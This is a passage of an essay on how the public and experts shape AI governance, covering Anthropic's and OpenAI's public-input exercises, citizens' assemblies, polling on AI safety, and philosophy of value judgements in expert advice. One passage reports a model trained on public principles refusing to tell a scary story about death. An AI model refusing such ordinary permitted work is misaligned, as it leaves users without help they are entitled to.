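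The controversial statements mostly disappeared because of how the organisers chose which statements to keep. Software sorted participants into two groups according to how they had voted. Each statement's score was the estimated share of the first group that agreed with it, multiplied by the estimated share of the second group that did. The organisers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 ideas, which put the cut-off score at 0.723.

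| Agreement in first group | Agreement in second group | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 0.90 | Included |
| 85% | 85% | 0.7225 | Just misses |
| 100% | 70% | 0.70 | Dropped |
| 90% | 30% | 0.27 | Dropped |

(The percentages are made up, but the cut-off is the real one.)

This scoring rule stops a large group from imposing its views on a small one, and keeping the list to its usual length made the training more likely to work. But the rule tends to exclude trade-offs, because it keeps only statements that both groups like. One of the organisers' statements was that the AI should put the common good above individual rights, and another was that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. The two groups disagreed about both, so neither went into the constitution, even though these are the kind of choices Christiano reserves for citizens.

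The public constitution tells the model to be as helpful to the user as possible and also to be the least likely to cause harm, and these principles can conflict when the model answers a user's request. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such conflicts "up to the model" and that settling them will need much more human input.

The organisers also had to decide how much each idea should count. They merged ten statements about objectivity into four, reasoning that participants had often repeated an idea without seeing that someone else had suggested it. That seems fair, but they didn't do the same to Anthropic's constitution, in which the word "harmless" appears six times. Repeating an idea gives it more weight in training, so the company's staff could emphasise what mattered to them in a way the public couldn't.

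About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public's put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues then trained one model on each constitution, keeping everything else the same. The two models did about equally well on language and maths tests, and the public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why it was real, while the other declined to take a view.

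The model trained on the public's principles also refused to tell a scary story about death. One principle was to choose the "least scary" response, which presumably seemed sensible to participants thinking about threatening robots. They had voted on general rules without seeing how these would affect a model's responses, and Huang and colleagues suggest showing examples next time.

Anthropic did not promise to use the results, but it later used one of the clauses to train a publicly released model, according to *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025). Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't ask about the company's organisational or governance decisions, and they worry that their work could distract from the need for public input on them.

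### Ranking OpenAI's answers

OpenAI, which publishes a Model Spec describing how its models should behave, did almost the opposite in 2025. It showed people examples and worked out the rules from their reactions. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All of them had to be able to read English.

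OpenAI selected the prompts, and each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 of them. For each prompt, participants ranked four answers written by AI models, three of which were meant to cover a realistic range of opinions. They also explained their rankings and could write their own criteria for judging an answer. But they couldn't add a fifth answer, so anyone who disliked all four could only rank them against each other, like the voters who wanted 40 but could choose only between 10 and 0.

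OpenAI wanted to know whether people agreed with its Model Spec, but it didn't ask them to read it. It compared people's rankings of a set of answers with an AI model's rankings of the same answers according to the Spec. The rankings agreed about 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI took this as a sign that people largely agree with the Spec, though it points out that the ranking model had earlier been trained on data about human preferences. Some of the agreement could therefore reflect what the model had learned about those preferences rather than the Spec's content.

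The prompts also limited what people could disagree with. OpenAI lists the principles behind the prompts, which include fairness, empathy, expressing uncertainty, and not producing erotica or gore. These principles concern how a chatbot should talk to its users. People who thought OpenAI was releasing models too quickly had no prompt where they could say so.

Participants and the Spec differed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI's researchers and an AI model turned these differences into proposed changes, and the company's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. OpenAI didn't ask the participants whether the proposals reflected what they meant. It also said it was less likely to adopt changes to its highest-ranking rules.

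LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that participants supported allowing erotica and political content tailored to particular audiences, and that OpenAI adopted neither change. OpenAI had reasonable grounds for caution because, as it acknowledges, participants judged each case in isolation, without weighing trade-offs. Someone shown a single erotic reply isn't asked to think about children using the same product, and someone who likes one tailored political message may not want a campaign to send ten million of them.

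However, OpenAI designed the exercise without putting the trade-offs to participants, so its own staff had to weigh them afterwards and then overruled the participants' preferences. A second round could have explained the risks and asked whether people still wanted the change.

Seven weeks later, OpenAI said it would allow erotica for adults after all, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*. This matched the participants' view. They may have had some influence, but the company chose when to change its policy and on what grounds.

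### Assemblies in Ireland and Switzerland

Mini-publics give people more time and usually let them write their own recommendations. In Ireland, an organisation of patient groups, scientists and industry convened a 24-person citizens' jury on AI in healthcare. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reports that the jury met between September and December 2024 and made 25 recommendations. The jury called for strong legislation and regulation, and said AI should always work alongside humans.

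The Swiss exercise had a much broader subject. The AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, set it up with researchers at the University of Geneva and the association Demoscan, according to EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* reports that the organisers surveyed 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland and asked 40 randomly selected citizens to deliberate. Those 40 people drafted and approved 20 proposals themselves.

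The Swiss proposals address many issues that AI developers' safety frameworks leave out. The assembly wanted society to prepare for changes in work, support people who have to change careers, label things made by humans and strengthen copyright. According to the EPFL AI Center, it also wanted to promote human contact in an "all-AI" world. That last aim is an end in itself and would be hard to express as a company's capability threshold.

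Neither body could require anyone to act. The Swiss centre hopes that its report will be a "compass" for policymakers, who can ignore it. The Irish organisers don't run the health service. The members wrote the recommendations in both exercises, but an organisation had already chosen the subject.

Organisers also affect the result by choosing the speakers. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* describes an American assembly that took great care over recruitment. Its organisers posted 15,000 letters and delivered about 250 more by hand to social services and care providers, to reach people who might not have a permanent address. The speakers included AI specialists and a law professor, but also a city councillor who works for Dell Technologies and the head of the company Civic Marketplace. An assembly that hears from people who sell technology to governments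 should also hear from someone who thinks governments should buy less of it, even if all the speakers gave excellent advice.

### California asks about work

California made the largest invitation of 2026 when it opened its online programme, Engaged California, to every resident for a discussion of AI and work. It had first used the programme after the Los Angeles fires, when thousands of people helped to set priorities for the recovery. From 7 May to 2 July, residents could give their views on how AI might affect the job market and the way they do their own jobs (Engaged California, *Impact of AI on work*, 2026). They could also suggest things for the government to do (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time*, 2026).

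Smaller groups then discussed the ideas online. According to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you on AI*, the state chose the groups by lottery from first-phase participants who had said they were interested, and it based the topics on what people had written. This gave participants some control over the agenda. But people who sign up for a government website on AI probably care more about it than other residents do, and a lottery among volunteers can't correct for that. The California Governor's Office also wanted the groups to reflect the state's workforce, which leaves out most retired people, though AI affects them too.

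The results went well beyond the question. Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the most support in the October report:

- holding AI companies accountable for the harm they cause
- protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources
- setting rules for where and how AI can be used safely

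The state had asked about jobs, but none of these themes is specifically about jobs. One participant wanted companies to test models for bias before releasing them, and another wanted to make them "open up their black box". The announcement doesn't give the number of people who raised each theme, so it isn't clear how much more common these themes were than proposals about work. Accountability and safety rules could also protect workers. Even so, many people evidently used a question about employment to talk about who should control AI companies.

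The state says the recommendations will help guide policy. Newsom had signed SB 53 a year earlier, so the public could influence its definition of a catastrophe only through an amendment. A California bill proposed making Engaged California permanent, which would let the state ask the public about other topics in the future.

### Five questions about each exercise

| | Anthropic, 2023 | Ireland, 2024 | OpenAI, 2025 | Switzerland, 2025 | California, 2026 |
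|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the topic? | The company and its partner | A health organisation | The company | A university centre and its partners | The state government |
| Who wrote the options? | Organisers started the list; participants wrote most of it | The jurors | AI models, for prompts the company had selected | The citizens | Residents suggested ideas |
| Could participants add options? | Yes, subject to moderation | Yes | No, but they could add comments and criteria | Yes | Yes |
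| Could they reject the project itself? | No | Only as advice | No | Only as advice | Only as advice |
| Was anyone bound by the result? | No | No | No | No | No |

The exercises differ most in who wrote the options. Anthropic let participants write most of the statements, whereas OpenAI chose what its participants would rank. All five exercises are the same on the last question.

Participants in the company exercises could refuse to take part, but that isn't the same as rejecting the project. If someone had told Anthropic, "Don't build a more powerful chatbot until the law catches up," a moderator applying the criteria consistently would have removed the statement as irrelevant because it isn't a rule a chatbot can follow. In Switzerland, the same person could have persuaded the other 39 citizens to propose a moratorium, although nobody would have had to adopt it.

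Ovadya and colleagues offer a scale of how much power an organisation has handed to the public. At level 0, the organisation decides alone. At level 1, it chooses when to ask the public for input and on what subject, and interprets the answers as it sees fit. At level 2, the public produces a decision that takes effect unless the organisation vetoes it by a procedure fixed beforehand. At level 3, the organisation can reject the decision only if it turns out to be infeasible. At level 4, certain events automatically trigger a binding process, and at level 5 the public also controls when and how such processes happen.

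Ovadya and colleagues put Anthropic's exercise at level 1, along with Meta's Community Forums on AI. OpenAI's exercise also belongs there, since its reviewers could adopt or reject any proposal for reasons they hadn't set out in advance. Anthropic could have reached level 2 and kept its veto by publishing beforehand how it would merge the statements and its grounds for rejecting one.

Companies can hand over more power than this. Ovadya and colleagues place the decisions of Meta's Oversight Board on individual posts at level 4, because they are regular and binding. The board wasn't designed to represent the public, so it doesn't put citizens in charge, but it shows that a large technology company can agree to follow outsiders' decisions.

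Ovadya and colleagues argue that the case for making a decision democratically is strongest when it affects third parties who can't easily opt out and its effects are large enough to justify the effort. One of their examples is which safety thresholds a model must meet before release, but none of the five exercises asked people about that. Users can often switch chatbots if they dislike one's manner, but nobody can opt out of a pandemic that a chatbot helped to cause.

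### What the polls asked

Opinion polls come closer to the question of danger, though respondents usually accept or reject a finished proposal. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026), an opinion article for Tech Policy Press, cites a Wall Street Journal poll and a Quinnipiac University poll.

| Poll | What people supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | Immediate federal regulation | 57% |
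| Wall Street Journal | A pause in AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards can be put in place | 63% |
| Quinnipiac | Independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% |

All three results show majorities for more caution than the US government has so far required. The majorities differ by up to 29 percentage points, so people can quote whichever figure suits them. Wording isn't the only possible reason for the gap. Standards, regulation and a pause are different policies, and the two polls may not have reached similar people.

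The pause question combines two policies, one on AI development and one on data centres. Someone worried about electricity bills might say yes because of the data centres, and someone worried about dangerous models might say yes because of the pause in development. A person who wants to pause development but finish the data centres has no good answer. The question also states a purpose for the pause, which makes the pause sound more reasonable.

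The two Wall Street Journal figures don't quite match either. If 63 per cent want a pause and 57 per cent want immediate federal regulation, at least 6 per cent want the pause without the regulation. They might hope that companies will stop voluntarily, or they might mainly object to data centres. So not all of the 63 per cent would necessarily support a law that made companies stop.

Quinnipiac's question is better in one respect, because it mentions a drawback. But "slows down" could mean a delay of a month or ten years. As a made-up example, suppose that out of 100 people, 86 would accept a delay of one month, 60 would accept a year and 20 would accept ten years. All 86 would say yes to the question, although most of them would oppose a ten-year delay. A yes therefore doesn't show how long a delay people would accept.

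The word "independent" is just as ambiguous. Some respondents may have taken it to mean independent of the companies, and others independent of politicians. If the standards authority that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning claimed the support of 86 per cent of Americans, it would be assuming that people consider a body run by the developers independent.

Austin also claims more about public opinion than these answers support. When Altman said the world should accept some bad things in return for AI's benefits, Austin replied that the vast majority of people aren't willing to make that trade. That may be true, but a person can want independent standards, and even a pause, while accepting that some fraud and accidents will happen anyway.

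None of the three questions asked how large a chance of catastrophe people would accept. To find out, a pollster would have to specify the harm, its likelihood and the benefit. The pollster could ask about the earlier example of a model that finds medicines but could also help a terrorist, then vary the odds until the respondent changed their answer.

Even the answers to that question could depend on the range of choices offered. If the choices ran from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000, many people might pick 1 in 100 because it looks moderate. If they ran from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million, the same people might pick 1 in 100,000. A pollster could test for this by giving different ranges to different respondents, much as the framing experiments gave people different descriptions of the same disease. If the answers changed with the range, people wouldn't yet have settled on a limit, and it would be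 wrong to report one for them.

### Do people need a narrow question?

Organisers can reply that people can only answer narrow questions usefully, and they have some evidence. When Huang and colleagues ran trials without starting statements, participants were often confused and made suggestions the project couldn't use. OpenAI thought it better to show people concrete examples than to ask them to comment on a long document. Even Xiyue (2026), an enthusiast for citizens' assemblies, says in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that supporting deliberation in general doesn't settle which AI questions suit an assembly.

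The Swiss proposals give this reply some further support. An assembly with a broad subject can ask for ethical legislation and better protection from cybercrime, and almost every politician could agree without changing anything. Finding out how much medical progress people would give up for safety requires asking them that specific question.

But the participants also added things the organisers would have missed. Anthropic's constitution already forbade discrimination, but members of the public added a request for answers that suit people with disabilities. Californians who were asked about their jobs wanted AI companies held responsible for harm. The organisers would not have learned this if they had offered only a fixed list of options on retraining and unemployment pay.

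Moderators can also discard a participant's real goal when they enforce limits on scope. They removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because Anthropic's chatbot had no means of reporting anything, which was a sensible technical reason in 2023. But the statement reflected a view about how to balance law enforcement against privacy, and AI agents that use the web can now fill in a form on a police website. The organisers could have kept a list of such statements and given it to whoever decides what the models can do.

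An opinion article in the Miami Herald defends Engaged California by arguing that surveys reduce people's differences to an average, while deliberation tests their views against real trade-offs. Its two examples are whether to protect existing jobs or speed up retraining, and whether to tax the AI industry or protect California's lead in it. These are much better questions than whether people favour safety, but somebody still chose the two options in each. A person who wants to slow the release of new models until workers have retrained would have to reject both options in the first question, and a facilitator trying to finish on time might not record that.

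The organisers are right that people need a clear subject, but a clear subject doesn't require a closed list of answers. The Irish jury had a fairly narrow subject and still wrote its own recommendations. The need for narrow questions also doesn't explain why these exercises covered how a chatbot should behave or the future of work but left out the limits on catastrophic risk. For example, how to weigh deaths in one large attack against scattered deaths is a narrower question than any on the Swiss agenda.

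## Can experts advise without choosing ends?

Better organisers could have avoided many of the problems with these exercises and polls. But some philosophers think that even the most careful experts choose ends, because their technical work requires judgements about values. For example, an expert has to decide how much evidence is enough before she can say anything useful. People also often discover what they want only while working out how to get it, so whoever works out the details of a policy helps decide what it is for.

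### How much evidence is enough?

Scientists can never prove a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. A chemist checking that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison should be surer than an inspector checking a batch of belt buckles. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever consciously asked themselves this. Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

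People who test AI models for dangerous abilities take this kind of risk too. According to *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), a guide to designing such tests, evaluators have to determine the specific level at which an ability becomes dangerous. Suppose a laboratory scores models from 0 to 100 on how well they can guide a novice through making a toxin, and holds back any model that reaches a cut-off score. To see how well this works, it tries the test on 200 models, of which it already knows that 20 are dangerous and 180 are harmless. (The figures are made up.)

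| Cut-off score | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models held back |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 12 | 4 |
| 60 | 5 | 20 |
| 40 | 1 | 60 |

Lowering the cut-off from 80 to 60 catches seven more dangerous models and holds back 16 more harmless ones. That is worth doing if missing a dangerous model is more than about 2.3 times as bad as holding back a harmless one (16 ÷ 7). Lowering it further to 40 catches four more dangerous models and holds back another 40 harmless ones, so it is worth doing only if missing a dangerous model is more than ten times as bad. An evaluator who chooses 60 is therefore acting as if the ratio were between 2.3 and 10, even if she has never thought about it.

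The same reasoning applies to a single model. If a missed danger is *r* times as bad as a false alarm, the laboratory should hold the model back whenever the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 1/(1 + *r*). That threshold is about 9 per cent if *r* is 10, and about 0.1 per cent if *r* is 1,000, which seems reasonable if the danger is a mass poisoning and a false alarm means a month's delay. Two evaluators who agree that a model has a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous could therefore disagree about whether it passed, because they use different values of *r*.

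A more accurate test would reduce both kinds of error, but someone has to pay for it, and no test gets rid of them entirely.

### Judgements before the verdict

Rudner wrote about the last step, when a scientist accepts or rejects a conclusion. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Douglas argued that scientists take similar risks much earlier, where the people who use their results can't see those risks.

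Her main example is a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. They gave female rats different doses for two years and then looked for liver tumours. Regulators relied heavily on the results. In 1980 another expert re-examined the slides of the rats' livers for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 a team of seven pathologists did so at the request of the paper industry. The three readings of the same slides produced different numbers of tumours. The seven pathologists also disagreed among themselves and settled their differences by majority vote. Maine relaxed its rules after their reading.

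A pathologist who classifies every borderline slide of rat liver as harmless will make dioxin look safer than one who classifies them all as cancer. The first is more likely to expose the public to a poison, and the second to impose needless costs on industry. Hiding each rat's dose from the pathologist would normally keep these concerns from influencing the classification. It couldn't in this case, because the livers of rats on higher doses showed other signs of poisoning that any pathologist would recognise.

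People who grade AI tests also face borderline cases. A model might give nine correct steps and one vague one, and the grader has to decide whether a novice could have succeeded with those instructions. A minister who receives only the final score can't adjust for how strict the grader was.

Small samples cause another problem, which regulators of food additives also faced. With only 50 rats in each dose group, the dioxin study couldn't detect a 1 per cent rise in cancer. Similarly, a model that succeeds at a dangerous task in 1 per cent of attempts has a 60 per cent chance of failing every attempt in a test of 50. Scientists who find no sign of danger in a small sample have to decide whether to conclude that there is none. Douglas reports that countries which assumed a safe dose of dioxin existed set limits about a hundred times higher than countries which didn't.

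Douglas agrees that wanting something to be true is no reason to accept it, and thinks values should affect only how scientists deal with the possibility of error. She also exempts research whose mistakes would hurt nobody, such as work on the physics of atom beams. But a test for dangerous abilities exists to help people decide what to do with a model, so its errors would foreseeably hurt people.

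### Finding out what you want

The American philosopher John Dewey objected to the idea that people first settle their ends and then look for means. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he illustrated his objection with Charles Lamb's comic story about the origin of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside, people discover that the meat is delicious, and they start burning down houses whenever they want more. This does roast the pig, but they value the meal without thinking about what they give up for it. Someone who thought about that might decide that she didn't want pork that much.

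Henry Richardson applied this idea to government in *Democratic Autonomy* (2002). Legislators often pass laws with vague aims, and the officials who carry them out have to make those aims more specific, so officials are still reasoning about ends long after the vote. Richardson worried that they could come to dominate the citizens they serve, and he wanted public reasoning about ends to continue while agencies write the rules.

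Suppose a legislature asks a team of specialists to stop terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons, while leaving scientists free to use it. The team finds that the best protection is to give full access only to people whose identity and employer the developer has checked. This would shut out independent researchers and many scientists in poor countries, whose employers are harder to verify. It would also create a record of who asked about which diseases. The legislators never said how much they cared about privacy or about scientists abroad, because they didn't know either was at stake. If the team writes the rule without asking them, it will have decided for them how much each matters.

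This is a harder problem for Christiano than a vague instruction. The imaginary assembly asked for protection from disasters without losing the medical benefits, and one could reply that the citizens hadn't finished their share of the work. But if Dewey is right, they couldn't have finished it in advance, because some trade-offs appear only when a specialist tries to write the rule.

But Dewey's point doesn't prove that the specialists have to make the choice. The team could go back to the legislature with two drafts, one that checks employers and one that protects anonymity but accepts more risk. That would take time, and a long rule might raise dozens of such questions. Still, citizens or their representatives can set ends in several rounds, as long as someone notices each new choice and sends it back to them.

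### Are there any purely technical questions?

If every factual claim contained a value judgement, citizens and experts could not divide the labour between them. Holst and Molander reject this conclusion in *Public deliberation and the fact of expertise* (2017). They say that facts and values are often entangled in policy but remain logically distinct, since claims about how things are don't imply claims about how they ought to be, or vice versa.

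Holst and Molander use the example of regulating a toxin. Someone has to decide whether to count only economic costs or also how the harm falls on different groups, which indicators of health to use, and how much environmental damage to accept for economic reasons. These are questions about values. Once people have answered them, measuring the effects is fairly technical. Holst and Molander accept Rudner's point that deciding when there have been enough studies also depends on how serious a mistake would be. They think the two kinds of question can still largely be separated, despite some hard cases.

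This seems right, and the cut-off example supports it. The number of dangerous models that the test misses at a cut-off score of 60 is a fact, and evaluators should report the same number whether they want strict or lax rules. How bad it is to miss those models is a question about values. People who say "it's all political" have no grounds to complain when a company misreports its test results.

The two questions are distinct, but the same evaluator can answer both and report one number. Holst and Molander concede that experts' theoretical approaches may frame a problem in a way that tacitly favours some values, and conclude that institutions need ways to hold experts to account. They therefore defend the possibility of a division of labour but don't claim that experts will respect it without supervision.

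Holst and Molander also think people can be experts on moral questions, in a modest sense. Some people have more training in stating such questions clearly, working out what a value implies and finding conflicts between values. Someone with these skills could have helped the team that wrote the access rule by noticing that it involved privacy. Holst and Molander also count people who argue for particular priorities as moral experts. Citizens can listen to them too, but if a moral expert's answer goes straight into the rule, citizens are no better off than when an engineer chose it.

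### Saying only what is certain

Rudner anticipated the objection that a scientist should report how likely a hypothesis is and let someone else decide whether to act on it. He argued that to report a probability of 2 per cent, she has to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 2 per cent, and she could be wrong about that too.

*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) argues that scientists can avoid making value judgements by weakening their claims. They can report a range, show how the result changes under different assumptions, or say that an outcome is possible as far as anyone knows, instead of giving a plain answer or a probability. If they keep weakening a claim, it will eventually be as certain as the fact that coal burns or that plutonium is toxic. It could still be false in principle, but policymakers already rely on facts like these without worrying about that.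 Betz concludes that scientists can leave the decision about how much risk to take to people with a democratic mandate.

He points to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the body that reviews climate research for governments. Its guidance for authors distinguishes six states of knowledge, from a process scientists barely understand to a quantity for which they can give a full probability distribution. Authors are supposed to make only the kind of statement their state of knowledge supports, which might be a range in one case and only whether something will rise or fall in another.

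The laboratory could follow this advice by handing over the whole table instead of a verdict. It could add that the model's score is 45 if graders count borderline answers as failures and 65 if they count them as successes. A minister could then choose a cut-off herself and explain the ratio behind it to voters. This largely answers Rudner's argument as it applies to the final verdict, and it would be much better than reporting only that the model "did not reach the threshold".

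*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a proposal for common limits on dangerous abilities, is an example of hedging in AI. It separates inputs based on outside evidence from provisional guesses to be used until experts supply estimates. It proposes a minimum threshold for cyberattacks while noting large uncertainties, and it lists a key missing input, experts' estimates of how much AI helps at each stage of a biological attack. But it also argues that thresholds for misuse should be based on expected harm, and hedging the inputs doesn't address the concerns of people who would choose a different risk measure.

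Another limit of hedging is that the number of results grows quickly with the number of choices. If a test involves ten choices between two reasonable methods, there are 1,024 ways to carry it out. The laboratory can't run them all, and a minister couldn't read all the results if it did, so someone has to choose which ones to show her. Betz admits that scientists may lack the resources to find and report every uncertainty. He replies that they should get as close to the value-free ideal as possible, which is fair, but it means that real advisers will still make some of these choices.

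Advisers also have to decide how far to hedge. An IPCC author may be unsure whether the evidence supports a range for sea-level rise or only a rough order of magnitude. If she gives a range that is too low, towns may build their sea walls too low, but if she gives only the order of magnitude, they may not know what to build. Betz advises making the weaker statement when the stronger one is doubtful. That protects her from saying something false, but the towns may care more about getting a usable number in time. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), argues that advisers can't avoid value judgements for practical reasons, including the form in which they must communicate their results. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, add that research involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

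A hedged claim can have different effects depending on who has the burden of proof. OpenAI made the kind of cautious statement Betz recommends when it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber abilities. The company slowed down because it treated the failure to rule out a danger as a reason to act. Under Anthropic's draft bill, which requires the government to show a judge that a risk is imminent, the same statement would probably have had no effect. An adviser who says "we don't know" leaves the decision to whoever set the rule for what happens when a risk is uncertain. Betz assumes that a democratic institution will set that rule, but for most AI models so far the developer has set it.

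### Advising is more than reporting

*Scientists as experts* distinguishes doing research from advising. Douglas thinks scientists have the same moral responsibilities in both roles, because people treat what they say as authoritative wherever they say it. The paper accepts this but argues that advisers also have a separate job. They have to seek out policy-relevant knowledge, because research doesn't automatically supply it, and take into account what policymakers and the public know, need and value. The paper quotes Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology studies, who found in a 1990 study of American advisory committees that experts seemed "painfully aware" that their work mixed science with a lot of social and political judgement.

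Betz's careful scientist could therefore make only statements that are certain and still influence the outcome by choosing which ones to make. She could tell a minister a hundred true things about cyberattacks and nothing about jobs. Each statement would pass Betz's test, and hedging them wouldn't help, because the problem is what she left out.

Christiano accepts that individual experts may have values, because he relies on rivals to correct each expert and on experts as a group to reject policies that the evidence rules out.

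In *Expertise, policy-making and democracy*, Christensen, Holst and Molander (2022) discuss the philosopher Cristina Lafont's objection to this model. She thought the distinction between means and ends was too simple, because laws affect citizens' fundamental rights and so can't be treated as mere means. She later allowed that experts may give technical advice as long as they don't impose their own preferences. In a pandemic, for example, epidemiologists and economists can explain the choices, but citizens have to decide which economic risks to take to save lives. Christensen and colleagues reply that purely technical advice is hard to find, and not only because of questions of rights, since experts also touch on values when they evaluate levels of risk or consider who bears the risks.

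The filter works well against factual mistakes. If a party promises that a certain test will catch every dangerous model, experts can show that it won't. But the filter removes only what the evidence rules out, so it would let through all three cut-offs in the laboratory's table, which are all consistent with the evidence. Nor would any of them raise the alarm that Christiano expects when a party's science is bad.

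Competition among experts can help reveal a choice between ends if the experts want different things. An evaluator paid by a hospital and one paid by an AI company might choose different cut-offs, and a journalist who asked why would soon discover the ratio behind each. Rivals could also draw attention to the privacy problem in the access rule. But in the dioxin case, seven specialists who openly disagreed settled the matter by a vote, and the number that regulators used did not reflect the disagreement. Experts who want to look authoritative have a reason to settle disagreements this way. For competition to reveal a choice between ends, they would have to publish their disagreements instead of resolving them among themselves.

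### The honest broker

Experts can also try to present a fair set of options without recommending any of them. Holst and Langvatn observe in *Accountability of Expertise in Courts and Public Governance* that experts often frame the knowledge behind a decision, and so shape which policies people consider possible. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr asks in *The Honest Broker* (2007) what experts should do with this influence.

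Pielke compares four kinds of adviser to people a visitor might ask where to eat. A pure scientist explains nutrition and leaves the visitor to draw his own conclusions. A science arbiter answers factual questions, such as how far away the nearest Thai restaurant is. An issue advocate narrows the choice by trying to persuade him to go to a particular restaurant. An honest broker widens the choice, or at least makes it clearer, by giving him a guide to all the restaurants in town and letting him decide.

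Pielke doesn't object to open advocacy, but he worries about experts who present a political preference as if the science required it. People can disagree about when this happens. Pielke accused the climate scientists James Hansen and Stephen Schneider of mixing advocacy with science, but Betz (2010) called the allegations "highly misguided" in *Is scientific climate policy advice paradoxical and undemocratic?*

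An honest broker is a good answer to an agenda-setter who offers voters only 10 or 0, because she would add 40. If a list of AI policies covered only weapons and cyberattacks, she could add a release schedule that gives workers time to retrain. But she still has to leave things out, as a restaurant guide does. The guide probably won't mention cooking at home, and it might sort restaurants by price when the visitor cares more about how they treat their staff. Pielke recognises that one person will rarely see all the alternatives and suggests that a committee with varied views is more likely to, but someone then has to choose its members.

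### Mapping whole pathways

Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015), in *Cartography of pathways*, accept Dewey's view that people learn about their ends by examining the means. They propose that experts map several complete routes to a goal, including the side effects of each. According to *A policy advice model for the IPCC assessments*, a summary from the German climate institute PIK, experts should also examine how each option affects other goals, such as food security, energy security and the fight against poverty. If an option has serious side effects, people should reconsider both the option and the goal.

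For example, a government might aim to replace a tenth of its petrol with fuel made from crops. Experts who took that goal as fixed would look for the cheapest crop. Experts who followed Edenhofer and Kowarsch would also report that the policy raised food prices for poor families, and the government might then decide that the target was a mistake. The experts would have influenced the goal openly, by showing people its consequences.

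This handles the access rule better than the other replies do. A map with two routes, one checking employers and one protecting anonymity, would have shown the legislators a conflict they hadn't anticipated. It would also help with hedging, because an expert doesn't need to choose among 1,024 versions of a result if she can show that only three of them lead to different policies.

Experts can still shape goals through what they leave out. They may honestly describe the side effects of every option they present but omit other options. If they report harm to food production but not to privacy, people will revise their goals in light of only the harm to food production.

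### How carbon removal became a standard option

Climate scenarios are a good test of both proposals, because climate experts have long tried to inform governments without telling them what to do. The IPCC's 2014 report on cutting emissions, which Edenhofer helped to lead, drew on about 900 scenarios for doing so. Most of those likely to keep warming below 2°C involved removing huge amounts of carbon dioxide from the air later in the century. The usual method was to grow plants, burn them for energy, capture the carbon dioxide and store it underground. At the time, this hardly existed outside a few demonstration projects, and doing it on such a scale would have taken an enormous amount of land.

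In articles published in 2017 and 2018, the social scientists Silke Beck and Martin Mahony examined how climate scenarios came to rely on future removals of carbon dioxide. Governments wanted to know how they could still meet an ambitious target although emissions kept rising. Modellers found that their scenarios could meet it if they assumed large removals later. The IPCC then reviewed the published scenarios. Beck and Mahony argue that these pathways helped to make a speculative technology look like a normal part of climate policy. This could happen without anyone intending to promote the technology.

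The models typically looked for the cheapest way to reach a target, counting future costs for less than present ones. Suppose that preventing a tonne of emissions costs $50 today, and removing a tonne in 55 years will cost $200. (These prices are illustrative.)

| Yearly discount rate | Cost today of preventing a tonne | Today's value of removing a tonne in 55 years | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
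| 5% | $50 | $14 | Remove it later |
| 2% | $50 | $67 | Prevent it now |

The technology and its price are the same in both rows, but the higher discount rate makes it cheapest to emit now and clean up later, while the lower one makes it cheapest to cut emissions now. Economists can defend a high rate by pointing to what people earn on investments. But the rate also affects how much weight the model gives to people alive in 55 years, and they are the ones who will suffer if the removal doesn't work. A minister who saw only the cheapest pathway wouldn't know that anyone had made this choice.

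An honest broker who passed on all 900 scenarios would have given governments less variety than the number suggested, because the scenarios came from a few dozen models, many of which made similar assumptions about economic growth and cheap future technology. A reader might reasonably have taken the agreement between hundreds of scenarios as evidence that large-scale carbon removal was necessary. To widen the choice, the broker would have had to ask for scenarios that nobody had run.

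The IPCC's report also described the availability of carbon removal as uncertain and warned of risks. It estimated that meeting a strict target without capturing any carbon would typically cost more than twice as much, which is the kind of conditional statement Betz recommends. But several models couldn't meet the target without carbon capture, so the estimate came only from the models that could. Whether a model can meet the target depends partly on how much its designers think people would be willing to change the way they live, which isn't a purely technical question.

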